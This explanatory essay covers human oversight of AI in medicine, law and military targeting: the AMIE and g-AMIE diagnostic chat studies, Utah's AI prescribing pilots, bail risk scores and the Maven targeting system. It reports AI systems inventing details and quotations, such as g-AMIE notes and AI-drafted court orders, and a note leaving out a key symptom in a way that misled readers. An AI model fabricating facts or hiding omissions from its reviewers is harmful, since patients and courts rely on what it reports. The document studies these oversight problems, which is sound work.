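Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviews patients by text chat and suggests possible diagnoses. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tried it with 100 patients of a primary care clinic in Boston. Each patient chatted with AMIE from home up to five days before an urgent care appointment. The clinic then sent the transcript and a summary, including AMIE's list of possible diagnoses, to the doctor who would see the patient.

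Another physician supervised each chat live through a shared screen. Supervisors had to interrupt if they feared immediate harm to the patient or someone else, if the exchange with the AI was seriously distressing the patient, if they saw a potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. After the chat, the supervisor talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

The seven supervisors never had to stop a chat. They spoke to patients about AMIE's work three times: once to ask about symptoms that might have meant an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE after it referred to a past operation as upcoming.

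A hundred chats are too few to rule out a fairly common problem. If 3% of chats called for an interruption, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The researchers also planted no errors, so they could not test whether supervisors would notice one. They excluded pregnant patients, patients with mental health complaints and anyone who already seemed to need emergency care. Nobody in the study later needed emergency care, so AMIE's ability to recognise a real emergency remains untested.

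Eight weeks later, physicians worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record. AMIE had listed this diagnosis first for 56% of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, among its top three for 75%, and somewhere on its list for 90%. But in 52 cases the final diagnosis was a doctor's judgement that no test had confirmed, and the doctor might have read AMIE's list before making it. AMIE tended to be more accurate in these cases.

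Other physicians compared the diagnoses and treatment plans of AMIE and the clinic's doctors without knowing which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The doctors had an advantage because they examined the patient and read the medical record as well as AMIE's transcript.

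AMIE's confidence rose as a conversation went on, whether or not the diagnosis was right, so supervisors could not have used it to decide which chats to watch more closely.

Live supervision also takes a lot of staff time. Each patient needed a supervisor for the whole chat and then a doctor for the appointment. The supervisors described their role as mostly observation, the kind of uneventful monitoring that Bainbridge thought nobody could do well for long. Brodeur and colleagues mention a slightly looser arrangement at the company Alan, where a physician has to rate each of a chatbot's replies within 15 minutes, so a physician must still be available whenever patients are chatting.

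### Approving the advice later

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, separated the interview from the doctor's review so that the doctor could do the review later. Their version of AMIE, g-AMIE (guardrailed AMIE), takes the patient's history but must leave all individual advice to the doctor, including any diagnosis and any recommendation of treatment, tests, referrals or lifestyle changes.

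An agent built to be helpful may give advice when a worried patient presses for it, so a second agent checks each message before the patient sees it and revises any that contain advice, up to three times. When an actor playing a patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry but replied that it could not discuss specific possibilities.

When the researchers tested this check on conversations that three medical students had labelled, it was about 96% accurate, but the students had agreed with each other on only 80% of the messages. In one borderline case, g-AMIE suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings.

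After the interview, g-AMIE drafts a message to the patient and a SOAP note, a standard four-part medical record. The subjective part covers what the patient reports, and the objective part covers measurements and test results. The assessment gives the likely diagnoses, and the plan lists the next steps.

Vedadi and colleagues designed the doctor's review screen with 10 outpatient physicians. In one-hour sessions, the physicians explained how they used patient records to make decisions, then spent 20 minutes sketching the screen they would want. They all asked for SOAP notes and easy access to the full conversation, and they wanted to be able to edit everything g-AMIE wrote.

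The finished screen, called the clinician cockpit, has the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. A doctor who doubts something in the note can check it against what the patient wrote. After editing the note and message, the doctor either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. Doctors who used the screen told the researchers they also wanted to be able to call the patient, schedule tests or send for an ambulance.

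The researchers tested the system on 60 invented cases with actors as patients. Each actor played the same case once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to avoid giving individual advice. More experienced doctors, the overseers, then reviewed the notes and messages without knowing whether g-AMIE or a clinician had conducted the interview. The third row of the table shows the overseers' own decisions. A language model scored the diagnoses in the second row against the known answers, and independent physicians judged the other two rows.

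| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Favourable rating for overall quality after review | 68% | 43% | 35% |

The clinicians had no training in conducting consultations by text or in withholding advice, which doctors usually give as they talk to a patient. Vedadi and colleagues, who all worked for Google, warn against treating the comparison as a measure of how well clinicians perform in practice.

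Overseeing doctors spent about 40% less time reviewing a case from g-AMIE than doctors in an earlier study had spent on a complete text consultation. Interviewing by text is slow, so the saving over an ordinary visit may be smaller. The overseers also spent slightly longer reviewing g-AMIE's cases than the clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were longer. They said that editing these notes was mentally demanding.

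Independent physicians judged that the overseers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in about 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. The overseers did better with the early-career doctors' cases, where their edits improved the diagnoses 20% of the time. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people add least when the AI is better at the task than they are.

Doctors' edits also tended to make g-AMIE's choice of tests worse, but they improved its follow-up recommendations. The review might therefore be more useful if the screen directed the doctor's attention to follow-up instead of inviting changes to everything.

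The overseers also missed problems. In 43% of g-AMIE's cases, independent physicians thought that the overseer had not edited the message to the patient appropriately. Some of these may have been ordinary disagreements between doctors, since the researchers found that overseers consistently corrected details g-AMIE had made up. But omissions can be harder to spot. One of g-AMIE's notes left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then gave reasons why an inflamed gallbladder was less likely, which a doctor who read only the note would have had no reason to question.

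The reviewing doctor remains accountable for the advice, and the researchers told reviewers to act as if they would be responsible for what happened to the patient. This gives doctors good reason to read the transcript, but reading one for every patient takes up some of the time the system is meant to save.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has agreed to let AI systems prescribe with less and less review by doctors. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the office can temporarily adjust how the rules apply to a company's product if the agency that regulates the industry also signs the agreement.

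The company Doctronic began renewing prescriptions under such an agreement in January 2026. Its AI can renew a drug that a clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days, but cannot change the treatment or renew controlled substances. The list of drugs it can renew has 192 entries, ranging from vitamin D to the blood thinner apixaban. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the AI checks the prescription against electronic prescription records. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and whether the drug is still working.

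Nolla Health's AI issues new prescriptions for acne, but only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported its approval in October. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes it as already prescribing for some patients.

Both pilots loosen oversight in three stages:

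| Doctor's role | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews every prescription before it goes to the pharmacy | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Reviews every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Reviews a sample afterwards | 5–10% of renewals, monthly | Weekly sample |

Doctronic must show that the system is consistently safe before it can move to the next stage. After about three months it was still in the first stage, according to *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page on the pilot. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which its AI and the doctors disagreed, and classed the risk as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses.

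The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms of Doctronic's pilot. Despite the word "draft" in the title, the parties signed it in October 2025. The AI has to refer complex cases and conflicting information to a physician, and patients can ask for one at any point. Pharmacists can also refer a renewal to a physician, and they can identify the AI's renewals by a label.

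The state can tighten oversight of the whole pilot by amending the safety plan or demanding more detailed reports, and it can end the agreement at any time for any reason. Doctronic must send monthly reports that include how often doctors agreed with the AI. But its plan doesn't set a minimum agreement rate below which doctors must return to reviewing every renewal, so officials would have to notice a problem and decide it was serious enough to require that.

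### Who is liable

Doctronic is "fully responsible" for operating and monitoring its system, and patients keep any legal remedies they already had against the company. Utah has promised not to discipline doctors just for being named as the prescriber on the AI's renewals, provided they have no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider. In the later stages, a prescription may therefore carry the name of a doctor who had no part in the decision.

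The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers Nolla, also preserves claims against the company by people who are physically harmed, except under laws that the agreement waives. Utah places more of the responsibility on the company that runs the AI than Penda did, where the clinical officer remained fully responsible. That makes sense when the doctor reviews only a sample, but a patient may still struggle to prove that a particular renewal caused the harm.

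### Objections to the pilots

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. They feared that the AI would authorise refills without the necessary clinical oversight. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal, and they invited the board to examine the results as they came in. This answers the objection for the first stage, but the board's concern applies mainly to later stages, when patients will get their medicine before any physician reviews the renewal.

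Another objection is that the AI has limited information about the patient. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the complaint that Doctronic's system cannot measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, whereas a pharmacist can. The AI also asks patients whether they have had the recommended laboratory tests, and some will not remember. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), officials considered whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record.

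Doctronic replies that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. It also says that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas, and a patient who cannot get a renewal may stop taking a drug they need. The fair comparison is therefore with ordinary renewals, including late and missed ones, rather than with a full medical examination.

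The evidence Doctronic offered in its application does not make that comparison. In a study of 500 urgent care telehealth consultations, its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The company's chief executive co-wrote the study. It tested diagnosis and treatment of new complaints, but renewing a blood thinner requires different knowledge, such as whether the patient's kidney function has worsened since the last prescription.

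### How many errors a sample would catch

Suppose an AI issues 200 prescriptions a week and a doctor reviews 20 of them, chosen at random. Suppose also that errors are independent and that the doctor recognises every error in the sample. If a share *p* of prescriptions are wrong, the chance of catching at least one error in a given week is

1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰.

The table shows the result for three error rates.

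| Share of prescriptions that are wrong | Chance of catching an error in one week | Weeks needed for a 95% chance | Wrong prescriptions issued by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 64% | 3 | About 30 |
| 1 in 200 | 10% | 30 | About 30 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1% | 300 | About 30 |

The last column is the same in every row because a doctor who reviews a tenth of the prescriptions sees about a tenth of the errors, however rare they are. With a 5% sample, the lower end of Doctronic's range, the figure would be about 60. By the time a doctor finds an error, the patient may already have taken the drug, so finding it mostly protects later patients.

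Doctors will also miss some of the errors they review. If they catch half, it would take about 60 weeks to have a 95% chance of catching an error that affects 1 prescription in 200. That is longer than the initial 12-month term of Utah's agreements with both companies.

Reviewing every prescription works better, but only while the full review continues. If each of Nolla's first 500 patients received one prescription, an error affecting 1 in 200 prescriptions would have a 92% chance of appearing at least once, but one affecting 1 in 2,000 would have only a 22% chance. The pilot could therefore reach the sampling stage without a recorded error and still have a rare but dangerous fault.

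Random samples are more useful for detecting a sudden rise in errors. If a software update raised the error rate from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20, the doctor would have an 87% chance of seeing an error within two weeks, but one error would not show that the rate had risen. To catch rare errors sooner, a company could have doctors review every renewal of the most dangerous drugs and a random sample of the rest. It would still need the sample because some faults will occur where nobody expected them.

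### Whether overseers keep their skill

All these arrangements rely on doctors who can tell when the agent is wrong. Bainbridge argued that operators lose such skills when a machine does the work for them. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible polyps (growths in the bowel). The centres still performed some colonoscopies without the AI, and the researchers compared those from the three months after its introduction with colonoscopies from the three months before.

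Doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before the change and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the result was not simply due to beginners failing to learn.

The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use the AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, with and without AI, and busier doctors may have searched less carefully. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, also lower than the unaided rate before AI was introduced. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that the AI could not make up for it, or the patients or working conditions had changed. Three months is too short to show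 whether a loss of skill would continue, level off or reverse with practice.

Later evidence is less direct. In Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment, participants' unaided judgement did not get worse, but 40 recordings are far too few for a skill to fade. In Nairobi, red alerts on first drafts fell, which may even mean that clinicians using AI Consult gained skill.

The difference may depend on whether the doctor or the AI does the work first. AI Consult's users still interviewed patients and made their own diagnoses before seeing its criticism, so they kept practising. A doctor who mainly reviews g-AMIE's notes gets less practice at taking a history, as does one who checks only a few AI prescription renewals a week at deciding on renewals.

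Such a decline would be hard to detect in Doctronic's pilot, because one of its main measures of safety is how often doctors agree with the AI. If the doctors lost skill or became used to accepting the AI's decisions, agreement could rise without the AI improving.

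## Judges with risk scores and judges with drafting tools

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge has to predict whether the person will return to court and avoid committing a crime before trial, and can't confirm the prediction before deciding. Many courts give judges a risk score to help. One of the most widely used is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of jurisdictions had adopted by 2020, according to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020).

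### How a record becomes a recommendation

The PSA uses nine facts about a defendant's age, current charge and criminal history, and does not use race or gender. Staff look up the facts, and software adds up points for three outcomes: missing a court date, being arrested for a new crime, and being arrested for a new violent crime. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide for the courts that use it, gives all the weights. The table applies them to an invented 21-year-old arrested for theft.

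| Fact about the defendant | Missed court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another charge is pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One earlier conviction, for a misdemeanour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Missed one court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | not used |
| Aged 22 or younger | not used | 2 | not used |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | No violence flag |

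Anyone with the guide can work out what would change these results. If the defendant were 23, the score for a new arrest would fall to 4. If his lawyer showed that the missed court date was a clerk's mistake, the score for missing court would fall to 3 and the score for a new arrest to 4. If the police had arrested him for a violent offence instead of theft, he would get two more points, enough to trigger the violence flag. In Dane County, Wisconsin, when prosecutors had not settled on a charge by the first hearing, staff used the one the police recommended, so a police officer's choice of charge could decide whether the judge saw a violence flag.

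The scores rank defendants by risk, and each county writes a second table that turns them into recommendations. Dane County's table had four levels: release without payment, bail of up to $500, bail of $501 to $2,500, and bail above $2,500. The same 21-year-old could get different recommendations in different counties, because the second table also reflects local law, resources and views about how much risk to accept. A judge who rejects a recommendation may agree with the score but disagree with the county's policy.

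Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires courts to show all nine facts and all three results in every report. To avoid mistakes, it also forbids staff from calculating the scores by hand.

### The Dane County trial

Researchers at Harvard's Access to Justice Lab tested the PSA in Dane County from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Judicial officers called commissioners held the first hearings in a courtroom attached to the jail. They usually dealt with 20 to 40 people in an afternoon and spent three to seven minutes on each. A commissioner could release the defendant on a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return, or require the defendant to pay cash bail first.

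Staff calculated the scores in every case but gave the commissioner a printout only when the case number was even (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group. The printout showed the scores, the recommendation, and the age and criminal history used to produce them. In both groups, the commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and heard from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, who might mention the defendant's job or family.

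*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 of these cases, about 40% of the total. The table compares the commissioners' decisions with the PSA recommendation, which the researchers knew even when the commissioner did not. Its counts come from a 2024 version of the study.

| | Commissioner did not see the PSA (943 cases) | Commissioner saw the PSA (948 cases) |
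|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Signature bond, although the PSA recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail, although the PSA recommended a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Commissioners agreed with the PSA 70% of the time without seeing it and 75.5% of the time when they saw it, a difference of about 6 percentage points. A court that looked only at the 75.5% would greatly overestimate the PSA's influence. Commissioners who saw a recommendation of cash bail still gave a signature bond in 48% of cases. When the PSA recommended a signature bond, they demanded cash in 11% of cases. Commissioners gave 705 signature bonds with the PSA and 705 without it, so seeing it affected who got them more than how many were given.

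### Counting errors that nobody can observe

Ben-Michael and colleagues considered two kinds of error. A commissioner could give a signature bond to someone who was then arrested again, or demand cash from someone who would not have been arrested again on a signature bond. Court records can show only the first kind, because once a commissioner demands cash, nobody can observe what the person would have done otherwise. This is what statisticians call the selective labels problem, and it means the public can see a lenient judge's errors but not a harsh judge's.

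Because of the random assignment, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Each of these people either received one or faced unnecessary cash bail. If the group with the printout has one more person per hundred who received a signature bond and stayed out of trouble, it should have about one fewer per hundred who faced unnecessary cash bail. Researchers can therefore work out the difference in unnecessary cash bail between the groups without knowing how many people faced it in either.

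In the early data from Imai and colleagues, 53.1% of people in the group with the PSA printout received a signature bond and were not arrested again, compared with 52.4% in the group without it. This implies 0.7 fewer unnecessary demands for cash per hundred cases. Another 21.3% with the printout and 22.4% without it received a signature bond and were then arrested again. The two differences add up to about 1.7 fewer errors per hundred cases with the printout, but by a rough calculation the margin of error is about seven in either direction. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using slightly updated data, also found no significant difference. The trial rules out a large improvement, but not an improvement of a few errors per hundred cases.

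Comparing commissioners with the PSA alone is harder, since the trial had no group in which decisions simply followed the score. The records show how people behaved when a commissioner gave them a signature bond against the PSA's recommendation, but not how people would have behaved on a signature bond when the commissioner demanded cash instead. The researchers therefore calculated the most and least favourable results that the missing outcomes would allow. Across that range, following the PSA alone would have led to unnecessary cash demands more often than the commissioners' decisions did, with no clear advantage in preventing new arrests.

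Whether the commissioners or the PSA made better decisions depends on how bad each error is. For new arrests, the data favour the commissioners if an unnecessary demand for cash is at least 1.78 times as bad as a new arrest after a signature bond. Below that threshold, the data are inconclusive. For violent arrests, the threshold in the 2024 version was only 0.35. The 2024 version also reports a test in which the language model Llama 3 was given the facts that the PSA uses. Like the PSA, it recommended cash unnecessarily more often than the commissioners did. Llama 3 is now an old model, and it was not given the police account or the lawyers' arguments.

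The commissioners' overrides therefore seem to have spared some people unnecessary bail without a clear rise in new arrests, probably because the commissioners had information from the hearing that the PSA lacked. But seeing the score did not make them noticeably better at choosing when to override it.

### Why better-informed decisions changed nothing

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial's final results. The printout moved decisions towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 for a new arrest, like the invented 21-year-old, 58% got a signature bond without the printout and 45% with it. Most of the difference was people given bail of $500 or less instead. But the share of all defendants who were arrested again did not differ significantly (28% in the group with the printout and 27% in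 the other group), and neither did missed court dates, violent arrests, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

Danser and colleagues offer two likely explanations. The PSA may not have separated high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, where those with high scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. Bail may also have made little difference, since the researchers estimated that only about 5% of defendants would behave differently depending on the commissioner's decision.

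The second explanation affects how to read the error counts. If a commissioner requires cash bail from someone who would commit a crime either way, Ben-Michael and colleagues' method counts the decision as correct, even though it does not prevent the crime. Even a perfect prediction would be of little use to a judge if none of the available decisions would change what happens.

The trial could also have understated the PSA's influence, because the same commissioners saw the printout in about half of their cases and might have applied what they learned to the others. Imai and colleagues tested for this and found no sign of it, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect it. In the first year's data, Greiner and colleagues found that the type and amount of bail varied much less among cases with the printout than among those without it. This is a possible benefit,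 since two people with similar records may have been more likely to receive similar treatment, which matters to a court even if crime stays the same.

Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider research and concluded that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Whom judges override for

A 2011 Kentucky law made release without payment the default for defendants whose scores put them at low or moderate risk. Judges could override the default if they gave a reason. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that they overrode it more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. Judges in counties with larger white populations also changed their practice more. As a result, the racial gap in bail decisions widened, although the default was the same for everyone at a given risk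 level. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that the law increased releases only slightly, and that the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits.

In Virginia, judges sentencing people for certain felonies received a score meant to identify low-risk offenders who could avoid prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges often overrode the score to be lenient with young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend.

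Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they regard young people as less to blame. A judge can therefore accept that a 19-year-old is high-risk and still think a long sentence unjust. Researchers who judge overrides only by reoffending would count this leniency as a mistake. The Kentucky pattern cannot be justified this way, because the law does not allow race as a reason for refusing release. A court that wants to tell legitimate overrides from biased ones has to record the reasons and compare them across groups of defendants, because each decision may look reasonable by itself.

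Judges also differ in how well they override algorithms. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail judges in a large US city. About 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the rest did better. The Dane County result may therefore depend on the commissioners there, the information they had and the weakness of the score they used.

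A recommendation can also change who takes the blame. In later work on Kentucky, Albright found that lenient recommendations made judges more lenient, and argued that the recommendations protected them from blame if a released defendant went on to commit a crime. The judge remains legally responsible but can point to the recommendation.

### Is a readable formula enough?

In 2013 Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge who sentenced him to prison referred to his high-risk rating from COMPAS, a commercial tool. Its maker kept the weights secret, so Loomis could not have recalculated his score the way the PSA guide allows. He argued that the judge's use of the rating violated his right to due process because he could not challenge the tool's accuracy.

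In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that he could check the facts about himself that went into his COMPAS risk score, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. The court said that a score must not be the deciding factor. It also required reports containing COMPAS scores to carry warnings, including that the method is secret and that the scores are based on data about groups. These warnings do not show a judge which scores to doubt.

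The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that courts should not use secret or complicated models when a simple one predicts as well. She argued that an explanation added to a secret or complicated model can be wrong about how it works, whereas people can see how a simple model works from the model itself. One of her examples is a rule that predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. This rule was about as accurate as COMPAS. She also pointed out that typing errors in a defendant's record are harder to notice when the score is secret and complicated.

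Her argument is strong for predictions based on a short list of facts, and the PSA largely meets her standard. A defence lawyer can find a wrong entry, show how many points it added and ask the judge to disregard them. Loomis could have found a wrong entry, but he could not have shown how it affected his score.

But the Dane County trial shows that a court can have a readable formula and still get little from it. The scores barely separated people by risk in that county, and only a study of local outcomes, not the points table, could show this. Judges may not read the formula, either. Nicholas McNamara, a Dane County judge who reviewed bail after the first hearing, told the researchers that he paid little attention to the violence flag because he did not know how it was calculated, although the calculation uses five published facts and fits in a small table. He was one of the few judges who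 consulted the printouts at those later reviews.

### Two orders that AI helped to write

Staff in judges' chambers use language models differently, to research and draft. In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out serious errors. Both explained the errors in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October.

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders of the drug company CorMedix. The company's lawyers then found that his opinion misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and contained quotations that did not appear in the decisions it cited. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling him. His chambers banned this, but the ban was only verbal. The court released the draft opinion before his staff had done their usual review, which includes checking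 citations.

Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public education. His order named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law. He first attributed the problems to clerical errors, but later wrote in a letter that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order, and that the court had published an early version before the normal review.

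Both chambers therefore had a check that would probably have caught the errors, but staff published the drafts without it. The judges answered for the orders, which carried their names. Neals has put his verbal ban in writing, though it still relies on staff to obey it. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review each draft and staff to attach printed copies of every case it cites. His rule works even if a clerk conceals the use of AI, because staff cannot print a case that does not exist.

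### Court guidance and the evidence so far

In July 2025, the US federal courts' administrative office issued interim guidance that allows judges and staff to use AI but warns them not to delegate core judicial functions, such as deciding a case. The office asks them to verify everything the AI produces and holds them accountable for work done with it. Guidance for judges in England and Wales, updated in October 2025, also makes judges personally responsible for material published in their name. It accepts AI for summarising text but advises against using it for legal research that the judge cannot verify.

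Many court staff began using AI tools before their organisations had rules for them. In a UNESCO survey published in 2024, 44% of judges, prosecutors and other court staff from 96 countries had used AI tools for work, but only 9% said their organisation had provided guidelines or training.

Verifying everything takes staff time that the tool is supposed to save. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), a randomised trial by Daniel Schwarcz, Sam Manning and colleagues, law students worked faster on most tasks with AI. Those using OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview produced more invented material than students without AI. Those using Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves and links to real sources, produced about as much as students without AI. This supports giving chambers a tool that links each claim to its source, although the trial tested students on exercises rather than clerks drafting for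 a waiting judge.

Accurate citations would not make a draft neutral. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, in *Judge AI* (2025), gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether precedent supported him. Sympathy influenced the judges more than precedent did, while the model followed precedent and ignored sympathy. Some people would prefer the model's approach, but a judge who starts from its draft may adopt that approach without deciding to, and a citation check would not reveal this. The experiment tested the model alone, so it did not measure how much a judge would change the draft. Dyevre found substantial gaps in research on how judges respond to AI advice.

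### Checking a number and checking a draft

A judge can check the facts behind a PSA score in a minute or two, but can't check the prediction itself. In an AI-generated draft, a clerk can establish for certain whether a cited case exists and contains the quoted words. But a long opinion may contain hundreds of citations and quotations, and missing one invented quotation can be enough to discredit the order.

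Lawyers also see a risk score earlier than they see a draft opinion. In Dane County, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer had access to the same printout as the commissioner, so either could dispute an entry before the decision. Nobody outside chambers sees a draft opinion until the court publishes it, and the lawyers in New Jersey and Mississippi found the errors only after the courts had issued the orders. Before ruling, courts could give both sides a list of the authorities the judge intends to rely on, though this would cause some delay.

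Omissions are harder to catch in a draft than in a risk score. The PSA always leaves out the same things, such as a defendant's job and family, so a judge can learn to ask about them. A language model may leave out a different argument in each case, and the draft will read just as well without it. The judge has to know the parties' arguments independently of the draft to notice the gap. As a safeguard, the judge can write down the outcome and the main reasons before anyone asks a model for a draft. As with the doctors who recorded a diagnosis first, this helps only if the judge is willing to stand by those notes.

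## The Minab school strike and the Maven targeting system

People who live or work at a site on a military target list cannot dispute a wrong entry before a strike, as a defence lawyer in Dane County could dispute one behind a risk score before the commissioner decided. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A US targeting database still listed the building as part of a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The US was planning its strikes with the Maven Smart System, an AI-supported program, and critics soon blamed AI.

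Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. It put the total death toll at no more than 168, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Iranian state media gave a higher toll, 168 children and 14 adults, as Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that an internal military investigation pointed to US responsibility. President Donald Trump has said he does not think the US carried out the strike.

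### From data feeds to a strike plan

The US military introduced Project Maven in Iraq and Syria in December 2017 to recognise people and vehicles in drone video and other images, as Shabibi (2026) recounts in *Maven's dawn*. Google left the project in 2018 after protests about its part in AI targeting, and the software company Palantir stepped in. Palantir's Maven Smart System puts this image recognition in the same program as other intelligence and planning tools. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, and Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describe a process that runs roughly as follows:

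1. The system collects satellite images, radar signals, drone video and written intelligence.
2. Computer vision marks objects of interest, and a language model scans and summarises documents.
3. The system suggests possible targets and helps staff decide which matter most.
4. Staff plan each strike on screen, with suggestions about which munitions to use and how much fuel the mission needs.
5. A commander decides whether to strike.

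Maven therefore recommends (level 4 on the ten-level scale) and is not an autonomous weapon of the kind that Pentagon Directive 3000.09 governs.

Sources disagree about the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model inside Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude does not create targets directly but helps identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. In Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, a source close to Anthropic said that Claude did not draw up target lists. These accounts may describe the same work, since a point of interest can become a target once an officer approves it.

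US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations in the Middle East, said that work that used to take hours or days took seconds with AI.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but commanders could have spent longer considering each one. Albergotti's sources say that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. The base in Minab was a "deliberate" target, which staff choose in advance, and it was probably on a list that the US had built over decades.

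### How a school stayed on the list

Satellite images from 2013 show the building and the base in one compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. According to the Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder, the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. A US official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school, but that this information was not shared widely enough among intelligence and military staffs.

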